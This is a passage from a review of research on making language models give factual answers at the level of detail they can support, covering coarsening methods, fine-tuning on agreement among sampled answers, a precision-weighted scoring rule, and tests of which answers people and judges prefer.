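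Deleting doubtful claims did nearly as well here, with 98.8% of claims supported and 92% of the specificity kept. Huang and colleagues count a coarse claim as 0.6 of a fine one, so their totals imply that the method coarsened only about 260 of 11,705 claims. Few claims need coarsening when most are already supported.

### Training a model to choose the level itself

All of these methods edit or combine answers after the model has written them. Ellinger and Groh instead trained four models to give the right level of detail in a single reply. They asked each model for the birth and death dates and places of prominent people. The target was the most precise value shared by at least 16 of the model's 20 answers to a question. They then rewrote the model's own answers to state that value and fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. When no value was shared by at least 16 answers, the training answer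 was "I don't know".

The target depends only on agreement, so the researchers never told the models which dates were true. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) instead trains models towards the most informative correct answer. According to Ellinger and Groh, one stage of that training replaces a correct but less precise answer with a more precise one from the reference. A model that had learned only the year 1958 would be trained to answer "1 December 1958", which could make it more likely to give full dates for other people too.

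A small part of Ellinger and Groh's training data came from other GRANOLA questions, such as who founded a company. For these, they tested whether the model could recognize the correct answer. The model had to give that answer a higher probability than each of 20 wrong ones, under three wordings of the question, and pass the same test at every coarser level.

### What a date is worth

The score that Ellinger and Groh used to judge the results rewards a correct date by how far it narrows a span of 1,000 years:

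$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log(1000 / w_\ell)}{\log(1000 / w_{\text{day}})}$$

Here *w* is the width of the answer in years: 1 for a year and 1/365 for a day. A correct year therefore earns log 1,000 / log 365,000, or about 0.54 points. A wrong answer at any level of precision loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. The last column of the table follows from these values.

| Level of the answer | Points if correct | Certainty needed to beat "I don't know" |
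|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

If a model is 95% sure of Bils's year of birth, giving the year earns 0.46 points on average. Giving the day earns an average of 2*p* − 1 points, where *p* is the probability that the day is right, so it scores better than giving the year only when *p* is above about 73%.

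The training rule doesn't quite match this score. The rule requires 80% agreement at every level, while the certainty needed to justify an answer under the score is higher for a century than for a day. If the share of samples that agree equals the chance of being right, a model with 75% agreement on the day and 95% on the year would learn to give the year, although the day would score slightly higher. Under the same assumption, a model with 80% agreement on a century would learn to name the century, although "I don't know" would score higher. In practice, 80% gave the best average score of the four thresholds Ellinger and Groh compared, but only narrowly.

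### Mixed results across four models

The table shows the results for dates. The column for a single fixed level gives the scores when every finer answer is cut to that level. The researchers chose the level in hindsight to give the best score. It was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the other models.

| Model | Accuracy: before, after training | Score before | Score with DRAG | Score with a single fixed level | Score after training |
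|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8%, 56.0% | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4%, 69.5% | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0%, 70.1% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0%, 62.6% | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Ministral's results show why accuracy alone is misleading. Cutting all its dates to the year gave an accuracy of 74.53%, higher than it reached after training. But the cut also removed correct days and months, so its score was only half the trained model's. For Gemma, the crude rule of never giving more than the year worked better than training.

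Results were weaker for places. The scores of the three smaller models improved, but Ministral's accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. Gemma's score fell slightly, possibly by chance.

The choice of training answers seems to have caused the improvement in date accuracy. When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM2.5 on its own ordinary answers, rewritten in the same way but with the same level of detail, its accuracy on dates fell by a point. In a matched run, training on the shared values raised that accuracy from 14% to 58%.

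The gains also depend on the penalty for errors. If errors scored 0 instead of −1, training would lower Qwen's score on dates and all four models' scores on places. Someone who loses little from a wrong answer could reasonably prefer the original models.

The researchers then asked about relationships that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a book or owns a company. All four models gave more correct answers after training. The researchers also compared answers in pairs, using a fixed rule that ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. If both answers are correct, the more precise one wins. The trained versions of the three smaller models won more often than they lost.

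Training raised Gemma's accuracy from 25% to 36%, but the original version's answers won 47% of comparisons and the trained version's only 14%. In 916 of the 1,103 cases that the original version won, it had abstained and the trained version gave a wrong answer. Training meant to reduce unsupported claims had therefore taught Gemma to guess. One reason may be that Gemma's 20 samples agreed with one another so often that "I don't know" made up only 2% of its training targets, compared with 21% of LFM2.5's.

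### Agreement is not truth

Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. All 20 of Gemma's samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898, and the trained model answered "1898", but he was born in 1893. Coarsening removed the false day and month but left the wrong year in an answer that now looks more cautious. DRAG and conformal linguistic calibration also start from repeated samples, so they would probably make the same mistake. Calibration on known answers limits how often this happens but can't identify which answers are wrong.

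Many questions have no natural levels of precision. A date can be given as a day, a month or a year, but there is no standard way to give a less precise explanation of why a factory closed. Even the GRANOLA lists, which a language model wrote, are sometimes in the wrong order. Yona and colleagues manually checked the lists for 124 questions and found that 9% were misordered. One list placed "a public university" before the more specific "a public university in Utah".

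Ellinger and colleagues developed Granuscore to measure granularity without a fixed list of levels. One model represents words as points in a space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. A second model, trained on the GRANOLA lists, turns a word's position and its distances from 999 reference points into a score from 0 to 100, where lower means finer. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. Granuscore correctly ordered 89% of pairs of answers to the same question, but it has done less well on whole chatbot answers.

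Across four sets of questions, wrong answers were slightly finer-grained than correct ones, with average Granuscores of 66.0 and 69.6 (lower is finer). This fits the idea that models give too much detail, but the questions they got wrong also had much finer reference answers (45.8 compared with 59.4). Questions that require exact answers are harder, which could explain the whole difference.

A coarse answer can also avoid error by containing almost no information. Under Ellinger and Groh's comparison rule, replying "an author" to every question about who wrote a book is very safe. Generic answers of this kind won more often than they lost against all four models, both before and after training. Selective abstraction can also produce nearly empty answers outside factual questions. When someone asked why a friend had stopped replying after an argument, the advice at a high threshold became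 "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

### Whether people prefer the coarser answer

Goren and colleagues ran the most direct test of preference, comparing 100 original answers with their coarsened versions. GPT-5.6 Sol judged which answer in each pair was more useful, without being told which was the original. It chose the coarsened version in 58 pairs and the original in 21, and rated the rest as ties.

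The result depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the coarsened version won 18 of 20 pairs and lost none. For GPT-5.2, the most accurate of the five models on biographies, it won 3 and lost 12. In many of those losses, both versions were about equally correct and the original contained more information. Coarsening seems most useful for models that make many errors. For a stronger model, the lost detail may outweigh the gain in accuracy.

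The judge could consult two web sources for each pair and was instructed to consider factual correctness, so raters who don't check facts might choose differently. One person labelled 30 of the pairs and agreed with the judge on 25, but one annotator can't show what people in general prefer. Ordinary raters did not choose between "1958" and "22 March 1958" in any of these experiments. The closest comparison with human judges, by Bharadwaj and colleagues, used experts who did not check whether the details were true.

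Goren and colleagues point out that earlier projects on conversational systems guided annotators to prefer specific responses, and that some work on factual questions gave human and automated judges similar instructions. Raters who follow such instructions would mark "1958" down even if they had no preference for detail themselves.

A model trained to answer "1958" instead of an exact date could therefore stop doing so after a later round of preference training, as the birthday calculation suggests. Yona and colleagues suggest using DRAG as the reward in RLHF, so that a model gets a higher reward for matching the level of detail its own samples support. That would remove the rater's preference for exact dates from the reward, but it would also reward wrong answers that the samples support, such as Gemma's answer that Urey was born in 1898.
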